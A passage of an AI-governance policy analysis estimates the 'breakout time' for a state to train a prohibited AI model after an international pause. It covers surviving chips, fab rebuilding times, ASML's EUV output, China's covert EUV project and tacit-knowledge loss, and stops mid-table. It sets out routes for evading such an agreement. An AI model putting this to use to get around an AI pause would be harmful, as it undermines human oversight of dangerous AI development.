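time to a forbidden AI system = min(time using surviving chips, time using older processes, time using full rebuilding)

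Each time runs from the decision to the trained model, including any data center construction and the training. A state that already had 29,000 H100s in a working data center would need only the 100 days of training. If it had to build the data center first, and matched the record of four months, it would need a little over seven months. If the older-process route took 30 months and full rebuilding took 54, as in the example, the answer would still be about seven months, and it would stay there even if full rebuilding took 15 years. Removing the surviving chips would raise it to 30 months, and the 15 years would count only if the older plants were gone too.

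In Brown and colleagues' model, blocking one route helps little when others are about as fast. Their imaginary country had three ways to enrich uranium, which would take 192, 192 and 196 weeks at maximum effort. Blocking any one of them would gain the opponent no time, since the country could still use a 192-week route.

The rule slightly overstates the time if a state can combine routes. A state with 15,000 surviving chips would need the equivalent of only 14,000 more from an older plant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how much performance a state would lose by using older fabs, and gives 1.3-fold and 5-fold as examples. The size of that loss affects how many chips the plant would have to make and how much electricity they would use.

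### The "AI breakout time" proposal

In September 2026, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, an essay published online proposed designing an AI pause around a breakout time, as the Americans had done for the Iran deal. The limit would be set so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. Most other proposals for a pause limit a model's abilities, its training compute or the number of chips one organisation may hold.

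The author wants two to three years because the estimate could easily be wrong. Governments would still have time to act if a supposed three years turned out to be one, but they might not if a supposed one year turned out to be four months. The limit would also change. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause could lower the limit and order developers to delete their most capable models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that the response window shrinks during a pause, so some such adjustment seems necessary.

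The target would be hard to meet by the essay's own figures. The author thought AI was one to two years from fully improving itself, and that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were six to eight months behind the leaders. Deleting the leading models would therefore set everyone back by eight months at most, giving a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months. To be confident of more than two years, governments would also have to restrict chips. The essay accepts that limits on models and chips can be traded against each other, and suggests that a pause with a weaker permitted model and twice as many chips might have the same breakout time.

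The comparison with uranium needs some care. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a chip is really more like a centrifuge, because it does the processing and is not the material being processed. A data center is then like an enrichment plant. This changes the arithmetic, because a chip that has trained one model can go on to train another. The closest thing to a stock of enriched uranium is a trained model, which stores the work that went into it. The breakout formula for AI would then be roughly:

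breakout time ≈ (training compute needed − compute already stored in available models) ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each)

The subtraction is only approximate, because training an old model further may not work as well as training a new one from scratch. A model is also much harder to control than uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's parameters, which lets people with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. Bomb designs are also easy to copy, but a state with a design still needs the fissile material.

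The essay's main objection to its own comparison is that a better AI model helps researchers build the next one, while having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half. That is true of the quantity of uranium, though the last stretch of enrichment is still quick because most of the work comes early. However, physicists can calculate this in advance, and the centrifuges don't speed up as the work goes on, whereas AI progress may.

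Suppose a project would take three years at its starting pace. If the pace doubles steadily every year, it takes less than 20 months. If the pace doubles every six months, it takes about 14. An analyst who had measured the starting pace perfectly could still be wrong by a factor of two or more, which supports the essay's wide margin. But this feedback needs chips, and a state that had lost nearly all its chips could not run large numbers of AI researchers. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* also predicts that even very capable AI would help more with analysing defects than with the physical steps. The time to rebuild the plants should therefore be more predictable than the time to dangerous AI once the chips are available.

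The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem for the comparison. Iran had no bombs when it signed the 2015 deal, and inspectors knew how much uranium it had declared. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The example training run needs 29,000, or about one in 550 of them. Nuclear non-proliferation treaties require states to declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, as Baker describes, but nobody has a comparable inventory of AI chips. Chips would also be harder for border guards to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

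*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new AI chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment controlled by the main group of exporting countries has between 6 and 59. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, says AI chips typically last only a few years, while a plant can keep making them for many. It suggests banning all new AI chips if governments can't monitor production and prevent smuggling. Under such a ban, a cheater could rely on surviving chips at first, but would increasingly have to make new ones.

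## Rebuilding plants when the equipment makers survive

In case A, a state has lost its fabs but can still order machines from ASML and the other equipment makers. Chip companies build new plants under much the same conditions every year, so ordinary construction times are a good place to start. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a Georgetown University policy brief, VerWey (2021) measured these times for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average fab started production 682 days after construction began, a little under two years.

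Japan built fabs fastest, averaging 584 days, and Southeast Asia slowest, averaging 781. The average for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwanese fabs averaged 642 and Chinese fabs 675. Size made little difference. The 32 Chinese fabs that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 days on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs.

VerWey's average of 682 days probably understates rebuild time in some respects, because it runs only from the start of construction to the start of production. It leaves out design and permits, and many of the chips may still fail when production starts. Many of the fabs also made much simpler chips than today's AI processors, and the sample omits any fab still unfinished in December 2020, so some of the slowest recent projects are missing. In other respects the figure is too long, because the companies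 faced no emergency and the sample excludes extensions to existing plants, which are quicker. McKinsey's *Strategies to lead in the semiconductor world* puts a significant expansion at about a year and a new plant at more than three.

### From permit to working chips

The ranges below are rough, and apply to a large leading-edge fab at a normal commercial pace.

| Step | Usual duration | What it has to wait for |
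| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and permits | A few months to over a year | Decision to build |
| Building and clean rooms | 12–24 months | Permits |
| Delivery of machines | 12–18 months, longer when orders pile up | Order, usually placed during construction |
| Installation and tuning | 6–12 months | Clean rooms and machines |
| Test wafers until most chips work | 6–12 months for a copied process, two years or more for a new one | First complete set of machines |
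| Customer approval | 3–12 months | Chips that work reliably |

The first two steps vary most between countries. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, puts the total at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow American permits and to builders who don't work around the clock.

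After the building is finished, the owner still has to install ventilation and other services, then check that the temperature, pressure and humidity stay steady before moving in any production machines. Most machines take hours or days to install and tune, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, but a fab has hundreds of them and the most complex take much longer. A single EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

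Engineers then run test wafers. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to process, so a year allows only about four complete rounds of trial and correction, although engineers can check individual stages sooner. The last step, customer approval, includes reliability tests, which often involve running chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A government making chips for its own training run could skip much of this and replace chips that fail.

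### How long recent plants took

| Plant | Announced | First target | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | 2026 | Expected in second half of 2027 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | March 2021 | 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | Postponed to 2026 |
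| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | February 2023 | 2027 | Planned for 2027 |
| Intel, Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | 2025 | Postponed in 2025 to 2030 or 2031 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, more than twice VerWey's average. TSMC had never built a leading-edge fab in the United States, but it was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan. A shortage of skilled workers caused part of the delay. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the share of working chips is comparable to that in Taiwan.

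The longest delays in the table had commercial causes. Samsung slowed its Texas plant because it lacked customers, and Intel slowed Ohio to save money. A government in a hurry would have neither problem, so these plants are poor evidence of how fast a fab could be built. TSMC's second Arizona fab is better evidence. In January 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, moved volume production up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for it (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The building was finished, and TSMC planned to start installing machines between July and September 2026, which leaves roughly a year to install and tune them and run test wafers.

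Rapidus is the closest example of a newcomer starting from nothing. The Japanese government and a group of large Japanese companies set it up in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, using technology from IBM. It broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and started a pilot line in April 2025, 19 months after breaking ground. That July it showed working prototype transistors, which are much easier to make than a complete AI processor. Its plan allowed about two more years to reach volume production, so a company with no experience of the process could take longer to learn to make the chips than to put up the building.

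The Arizona fab has also depended on Taiwan for advanced packaging. Its first chips, including some for Nvidia, went there to be packaged, according to TrendForce. If Taiwan's packaging plants were gone, someone would have to build packaging lines elsewhere before such chips could be finished.

### Why damaged plants recover sooner

Renesas's chip plant at Naka, northeast of Tokyo, has recovered from three disasters in little over a decade. It makes microcontrollers, small processors that run cars and appliances. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut the plant's electricity and gas lines and threw clean-room equipment about. Replacement machines were hard to deliver because trains had stopped and there was no petrol (Design News, *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery*, 2011). Renesas still ran its first test wafers after six weeks and resumed mass production on June 1,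 less than three months after the earthquake. Renesas (2011) expected shipments to return to normal by the end of September, with help from other factories.

On March 19, 2021, a fire broke out in one of the plant's buildings. Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021) reports that the fire burned 600 square metres, or 5% of the clean room on one floor. The fire destroyed 11 machines, about 2% of the building's equipment, and Renesas later found that it had affected 12 more. Production stopped in the whole building.

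Renesas restarted production on April 17. It reached 88% of its pre-fire capacity by the end of May and 100% on June 24, 97 days after the fire, according to its *UPDATE 10* (2021) and earlier bulletins. The clean room was ready within a month, but the replacement machines took longer. In *UPDATE 4* (2021), Renesas had forecast that shipments would return to normal after about 100 days if every machine arrived by the end of April. Some arrived later, and Renesas then expected normal shipments in the third week of July, about four months after the fire.

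| Event | Main loss | Time to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naka, earthquake of March 2011 | Power and gas supply, displaced equipment | Under 3 months to mass production, over 6 to normal shipments |
| Naka, fire of March 2021 | 23 machines, part of a clean room | 1 month to restart, 97 days to full capacity |
| Naka, earthquake of March 2022 | Some half-finished wafers | 10 days to full capacity |
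| Toshiba, Ishikawa, earthquake of January 2024 | Exhaust pipes and other parts | About 5 weeks to near-full capacity |

The last two recoveries come from SemiMedia's *Renesas Naka factory loses 2-3 weeks of capacity due to earthquake* (2022) and Toshiba (2024).

Repair is faster than replacement mainly because most of the fab is still there. After the 2021 fire, Renesas still had the building, at least 95% of its machines, their settings and the people who knew how to run them. It needed no permits and no new process. It could also save about three-quarters of the wafers in production, so it had finished chips sooner than if it had started from blank wafers.

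The plant also had help from across the industry. After the fire, up to 1,600 people a day came from suppliers, builders and partner companies, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). In 2011 more than 2,000 outsiders came, and Renesas resumed mass production a month earlier than it had first planned. If every fab in Taiwan needed the same help at once, each would get far less. Naka's processes are much older than those for AI chips and use no EUV machines, so a leading-edge plant with the same damage might take longer to recover.

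### Estimates for the loss of Taiwan

The best-known estimate for replacing Taiwan's plants is from a consulting firm and the American chip industry's trade association (BCG and SIA, 2021). They wrote that if Taiwan's contract chip-making stopped permanently, building enough capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. A one-year stoppage would cost the Taiwanese manufacturers $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers $490 billion.

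They published no schedule to support the three-year figure, but it fits their separate estimate that a fab takes two to four years to build and bring into commercial production. The figure therefore seems to assume that the world could build all the replacement fabs at the same time. It covers ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, since Taiwan then had 40% of the world's capacity for logic chips, the kind that process data. The association was campaigning for American chip subsidies in 2021, so it had a reason to make the loss look serious. But three years was its minimum estimate, and AI has since made Taiwan's advanced plants larger and harder to replace.

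Later estimates deal mostly with the economic damage. According to Cult of Mac, a confidential 2022 report for the association found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11% and that most large technology companies had stockpiles for only a few months. In 2026 a New York Times investigation, reprinted as World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, concluded that companies' efforts to reduce their dependence would make no difference for years. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that American fabs will replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future.

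These are forecasts of what companies will do while Taiwan's fabs still work and remain cheaper to use. Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity* reports another such forecast, made in 2024 by BCG and the association, that the American share of advanced logic capacity would rise from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032. Companies and governments would build much faster if the Taiwanese plants were gone, but they would all be competing for the same machines.

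### How fast ASML could replace the EUV machines

ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts these at about 85 and 110 machines. By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

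According to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, TSMC had 130 EUV machines in mid-2024, or 56% of the world's total, and probably has about 200 now. A few are in Arizona. In a simple worst case, all 200 would be lost at the start of 2027. The time needed to replace them would depend on how fast ASML grew and how much of its output went to replacements.

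| Share of ASML's output used for replacements | Output stays at 65 a year | Output rises to 85 in 2027 and 110 from 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.1 years | 2 years |
| Half | 6.2 years | 3.9 years |

Rebuilding TSMC's plants would more realistically get half of the new machines than all of them. Samsung and Intel would want machines so they could take over TSMC's customers, and memory makers now compete for machines too. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* describes the memory makers' rush for places in the queue. A government could give AI chips priority over phone chips, but AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, so taking machines away from the memory makers might not help.

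The world might need fewer than 200 replacements, because newer machines print more wafers an hour. TSMC increased its output of EUV-made wafers thirtyfold in six years with about ten times as many machines, so each machine's output roughly tripled. If each replacement did the work of one and a half lost machines, 133 would be enough. ASML could deliver that many in under a year and a half if it met its plans and sent them nowhere else. But part of TSMC's gain came from its own adjustments and from protective films it developed in-house, so a less experienced owner might need more machines for the same output.

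These delays apply to replacing TSMC's whole output, and one training run needs far less. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, once estimated that ten EUV machines could support about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The full-size plant described earlier, at 20,000 wafers a month, would need about 13, or eleven weeks of ASML's 2026 output. The small line, at 1,000 wafers a month, would be enough for the training run and need only one EUV machine, plus at least one of every other kind of machine. So ASML's limited output could delay the return of a normal chip market for years without delaying a determined state's first large training run by much.

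### What a wartime effort could speed up

The permit stage would be the easiest for governments to shorten. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* identifies the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit before construction starts, as the main obstacle in the United States. An emergency law could waive that requirement. Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from a different federal environmental review in 2024, when there was no emergency. Builders could also work day and night, as they do in Taiwan, and a government could accept a plant that made fewer working chips, at higher cost, than any company would tolerate.

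Machine deliveries could speed up too, at least for a favoured buyer. ASML was close to fully booked for 2027 by the summer of 2026, so a new customer would normally wait until 2028. But machines for existing orders are already on the production line, and the Dutch government or an alliance could redirect them to a different buyer. Making more machines is harder. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* describes ASML cutting back its tests, turning research space over to production and removing bottlenecks at its suppliers. Since ASML is already taking these steps under commercial pressure, emergency funding might increase output less than the amount of money would suggest.

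Wafers would take about as long as usual to pass through the fab, though engineers could test several settings in parallel and learn more from each round. Skilled people would also be scarce. BCG and SIA estimate that a fab needs 3,000 to 6,000 staff. Most are technicians whom the owner must recruit and train. Evacuated Taiwanese engineers could fill many of these posts in one or two plants, but hardly in a dozen at once.

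A shortage of materials could delay a rebuilt plant even if every machine arrived on time. BCG and SIA calculated that if one of the three main producers of a gas used in etching were permanently lost, memory production could suffer for two to three years until new suppliers were ready. An estimate for case A would therefore be too short if the same disaster had also destroyed the chemical plants near the fabs.

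Before building new fabs, a rebuilding coalition would also look for shortcuts, such as extending working fabs or installing machines in empty buildings. The world has 31 fabs with EUV machines and may have 59 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city*. Adding ASML's shipments to the 2024 total suggests that more than 150 EUV machines would survive outside TSMC, though many of them make memory chips. As more countries subsidise their own fabs, losing any one region will delay the world less.

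### A range for case A

| Goal | Starting position | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29,000 H100-equivalents | Working advanced fab and packaging | A few months |
| Same | Working advanced fab, no packaging | 1–2 years |
| Same | Finished building, no machines | 1–2 years |
| Same | New site, emergency effort | 2–3 years |
| Same | New site, commercial pace | 4–5 years |
| All of TSMC's lost advanced output | Coalition with surviving fabs elsewhere | 3–5 years, longer if ASML cannot expand |

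In an emergency, building a new site would take an estimated two to three years. Allowing 12 to 15 months before the first machines go in, as at Rapidus, about a year for installation and test wafers, as TSMC plans in Arizona, and three months to make the chips gives a total of 27 to 30 months. The range is wider because work could be faster with a wartime budget, which no recent builder has had, and because Rapidus needed more than a year to get from its first machines to volume production. The estimate assumes that the team already knows the process and that packaging and memory lines are built in parallel. A newcomer could easily take four years even with unlimited money. The packaging estimate is the least certain, since none of these plants shows how fast a government could build packaging lines in an emergency.

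For the last row, ASML would need two to four years to deliver the machines on its current plans, and the final machines would need about another year to start producing chips in volume. BCG and SIA's three-year minimum therefore looks optimistic for today's larger industry, because it would require ASML to meet its targets and send nearly every machine to the replacement plants.

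## Rebuilding the equipment makers and their know-how

In cases B and C, the equipment makers are gone as well as the fabs, so a state would have to make the machines before it could equip a fab. It would still have the makers' engineers and drawings in case B, but not in case C.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would probably take the longest to rebuild. Each has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only 15% of the machine in-house, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). Other machines are easier to copy. In 2025, Chinese chipmakers bought more than 40% of their etching and deposition equipment from Chinese firms, but only 18% of their lithography equipment, and most of that 18% was for older chips and packaging (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

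### How long EUV took the first time

| Year | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese company NTT, presents the first images to a sceptical audience |
| 1997 | An Intel-led group starts funding EUV work at American national laboratories; ASML starts its own programme |
| 2001 | ASML assigns a small team to build a prototype |
| 2006 | ASML ships two prototypes to research centers |
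| 2008 | One of them produces the first full-size test chips |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine |
| 2019 | Phones with EUV-made chips go on sale |

These dates come from VerWey and from ASML's own history, Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022). Developing EUV took 33 years, or 22 counting from the start of ASML's programme. Jos Benschop, who led that programme, predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted he was off by 13 years.

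The mirrors have to be so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its bumps would be millimetres high, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). Engineers expected them to be the hardest part, but Zeiss made early progress, and Hofman writes that the mirrors soon dropped off the list of critical problems.

The light source took much longer. It drops 50,000 tiny beads of molten tin a second into a vacuum and hits each one twice with a laser, making a plasma that gives off EUV light. The weaker the light, the slower the machine prints. In a conference presentation, ASML's Stoeldraijer (2009) promised a machine for 2010 that would print 60 wafers an hour and one for 2012 that would print 125. According to WikiChip, the 2010 machine had a 10-watt source and printed at most 10 wafers an hour. Printing 125 an hour required 250 watts, and ASML did not ship machines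 fit for high-volume production until 2017, according to WikiChip.

More power also left more tin debris on the mirrors. The engineers reduced the debris by using the first laser pulse to shape the droplet before the second vaporised it, and later by halving the droplet's size. ASML and TSMC then worked together until a machine could print 500 wafers a day for a month.

Masks and resists also delayed EUV. A mask carries the pattern that the machine prints, and a resist is the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In the mid-2000s, the industry still had no reliable supply of flawless masks, no good way to protect them in use, and no resist that was both sensitive and sharp enough. After the machines arrived, chipmakers still needed one or two generations of chips to adapt their masks, resists and design software. Most of the suppliers are Japanese. VerWey lists two makers of the blank plates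 for EUV masks, AGC and Hoya, so dismantling or destroying the equipment industry would involve many more companies than ASML and Zeiss.

Shortages of money and urgency, rather than physics, account for some of the 22 years. The American government cut its funding in the 1990s. Engineers then found ways to make DUV lithography print finer patterns than expected, which made EUV less urgent. ASML ran short of money and in 2012 had to sell a 23% stake to Intel, TSMC and Samsung to keep going. The history is therefore a poor guide to the shortest possible time, though it does show which problems were hard to solve even with large amounts of money.

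### Why a second builder should be faster

In 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to DUV. Canon spent years on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams before each gave up. A second builder would already know that EUV works and much of the detail of how, such as the double laser pulse. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, said of China's attempt that "they aren't starting from zero".

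Nikon and Canon, however, both gave up on EUV, even though they were experienced lithography companies and knew which technology to pursue. They worked on it at the same time as ASML, but Canon dropped out by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Cost was a large part of the reason, since neither could expect to earn its money back once ASML was ahead. That would not deter a government rebuilding in an emergency. The American government had also barred Japanese companies from the Intel-led group's research.

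A state could save the most time by accepting an unproductive machine. Benschop said that in 2010 "the machine basics were there", and that ASML spent the following years making the machine productive enough to be affordable. A state that wanted only enough chips for one training run could skip much of that work.

One EUV machine as slow as ASML's 2010 model, printing 10 wafers an hour and broken half the time, would make about 3,650 exposures a month. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip needs nine EUV exposures, so that would be enough for about 400 wafers a month. With 60 processors on each wafer and 30% of them working, the machine would print about 29,000 working processors in four months. If only 5% worked, the same number would take two years.

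This is optimistic, because the H100 uses a newer process with more EUV steps, and the 2010 machine reached its top speed only with a very sensitive resist. But a handful of such machines would make up for most of that shortfall. A state could therefore start its first large training run several years before anyone could sell EUV machines at a profit.

### China's attempt

China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, so its attempt to build one is the closest existing test of a rebuild. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* described a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but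 people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

Most of this comes from two people whom Reuters did not name. They said the reverse engineering behind the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff. The project recruited recently retired engineers born in China, who knew the technology but had fewer obligations to their old employer. Some worked under false names. A Chinese recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000.

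The team also salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera above each desk records how they do it. The optics are the weak point because the project cannot get mirrors from Zeiss. Mirrors stopped being a problem for ASML early on, so a second builder's hardest problem may depend on which suppliers it has lost.

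Progress in 2026 was mostly in components and older machines:

- In July, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) carried a Reuters report that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun making immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water to get finer lines. It planned about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.
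- In August, Tom's Hardware reported that the Shenzhen prototype had still not exposed a wafer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100 watts of EUV light, against roughly 600 from ASML's sources.
- In early October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)).
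- A week later, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a light source of about 15 watts. It said 90% of the components were Chinese. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, mass production is three to five years away, and power and long-term stability are the main obstacles.

Langdao Silex is only two years old, and its light source is already somewhat stronger than the one in ASML's 2010 machine. But as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out, a lithography machine needs more than a light source. Experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.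 The experts are South Korean, and their country's chip industry competes with China's. They are also judging by a commercial standard that a government in a hurry could ignore.

If the project began in earnest in 2019 and produces working chips between 2028 and 2030, it will have taken 9 to 11 years. ASML took 11 years from the start of its programme to the first test chips. By this comparison, copying has so far been hardly faster than inventing. The comparison is rough because a test chip is easier to make than a useful one, and because the sources disagree about ASML's dates. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, whereas Hofman says ASML only assigned the team that year.

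China's DUV machines support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware reports that a Chinese prototype tested in 2025 resembled a machine ASML began selling in 2008, and that many critical components for the new Chinese machines still come from Japan. For most of the time between 2008 and 2025, though, Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML, so they had little reason to use a local one.

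China falls between the cases. It has a large chip industry, working DUV machines and a second-hand market in ASML parts, none of which would exist after a thorough dismantling. But it works in secret, under export controls, with only some of the people who know how to do the job. A coalition in case B would have all of ASML's and Zeiss's surviving engineers and their drawings, and should be much faster than China.

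### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Case C differs from case B because of tacit knowledge. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that losing such knowledge could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The physics is in textbooks, but they argued that designing a bomb also takes judgment, which people learn by designing and testing bombs alongside others who have done it.

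They recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bomb, because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet and British projects both took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though their scientists knew that a bomb would work and the Soviet Union had stolen American designs. Both projects also had less money and industry behind them, so missing know-how is only part of the explanation.

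The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that as the designers with test experience retired, their successors might have to reinvent the weapon rather than simply copy it. More than thirty years later, American laboratories still maintain their warheads without testing, but they have large budgets and a permanent staff, which a dismantled chip industry would not. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse when a country loses tacit knowledge and also breaks up the materials, skills and institutions that supported the weapons.

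The best-known case of lost know-how is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In the early 1990s the United States decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to resume making it, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. By then most of the experienced staff had gone, and government auditors found that the agency had kept few records of the process, as O'Donnell recounts.

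The agency tried three approaches at once: a new plant, small batches at a temporary site, and a substitute material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* puts the cost of the new plant at $50 million. Production resumed in 2008, about eight years after the decision.

The trouble arose partly because modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that the material needed to work properly, according to the popular history site Historic Mysteries. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also singles out the impurity in its note on a 2009 article from Los Alamos. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them would not have helped.

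The NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe. In a statement published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency says its difficulties were normal for any new production line and that retirements made them worse. Even if that is right, the agency had a budget and the recipe and still needed eight years to remake a single material. A more urgent effort, such as a wartime one, might have halved the time.

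An EUV machine offers many more chances for a surprise like this. If it had 100 critical components, each with a 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one surprise would be 87%. Engineers could work on all the components at the same time, but they couldn't finish the machine until the slowest component was ready.

### How long scattered teams would keep their skills

Retirement limits how long the equipment makers' know-how would last. If the ages of ASML's engineers were spread evenly between 25 and 65, a quarter of them would reach 65 within ten years and half within twenty. The effect on the industry depends on whether individuals hold the knowledge or whole groups are needed. Suppose only one five-person team can do some task. If the task requires all five, the chance that they are all still under 65 after twenty years is about 3%. If any one of them knows enough, the chance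 that at least one is still under 65 is about 97%.

If TSMC's expertise belongs to the company as a team, as Krueger claims, dismantling would be very hard to undo. According to Works in Progress, an ASML engineer similarly told the founder of a Chinese rival that his company couldn't copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. The Shenzhen project is evidence against the strong form of this claim, because it hired individuals, gave them false names, kept its teams apart and still produced EUV light. But it hasn't made a chip, so the knowledge it failed to gain through hiring, especially about optics, may prove essential.

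People also forget skills they don't use. ASML's and Zeiss's former staff would probably move into related work, such as industrial lasers or telescope mirrors, which would maintain some of their skills. A reasonable guess is that a government could reassemble most of the important teams in the first five years after dismantling, and could find at least a few veterans of most specialities after fifteen. After thirty, it would mostly be training beginners from documents. So the rebuild time in case C starts close to case B's and grows slowly, and an agreement would be easiest to reverse in its first years.

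### What would speed up a rebuild

Destroying a company's records would not remove everything written about EUV. VerWey notes that researchers published much of the work in papers, patents and conference proceedings, and libraries worldwide hold copies. These publications rarely give the exact settings that make a machine run well, but they would keep a new team from repeating the failed approaches of the 1990s.

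Surviving hardware is more useful. Engineers could study a single complete machine to see what every part looks like and how the parts fit together. China has made progress using salvaged pieces, without buying a complete machine. Dismantling would therefore have to cover spare parts, scrapped machines and auction stock as well as working fabs. The videos from the Shenzhen desks would also have to be destroyed, because they record some of the tacit knowledge.

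Money would speed up this work only to a point. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's research spending on EUV at more than €6 billion, and Works in Progress cites estimates that the whole industry had spent over $20 billion by 2014. A large government could spend that much in a year, paying for several rival light sources at once and ordering parts before the design was final. But a mirror would still take months to make, and a test of whether tin builds up over a month of printing would still take a month. China's project has thousands of engineers and very generous funding, but still expects to need a decade.

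AI systems could help with the intellectual work, such as searching old patents, rewriting lost control software, teaching new engineers and diagnosing faults from sensor data. Chipmakers already use accelerated computing for some of this work. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could calculate a mask overnight instead of in two weeks, and TSMC began moving it into production the next year. But using such tools in a working plant is easier than re-creating the plant's suppliers, and the physical steps would still take time.

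How much time AI would save depends on how much of the rebuild is analysis. If half of a ten-year project were analysis and AI made that half five times as fast, the project would take six years. If only a quarter were analysis, it would take eight. Part of this saving overlaps with the advantage of being second, because a team that already knows EUV beats electron beams would skip the years of finding that out even without AI. The rebuilding state would also need some surviving chips to run the AI, though running a model for a few thousand engineers takes far fewer chips than training one.

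### Ranges for the three cases

The table assumes an emergency effort by a coalition of rich countries. A single state would need longer.

| Case | 29,000 H100-equivalents | TSMC's present advanced output | Sourced figures behind the range | Judgments behind the range |
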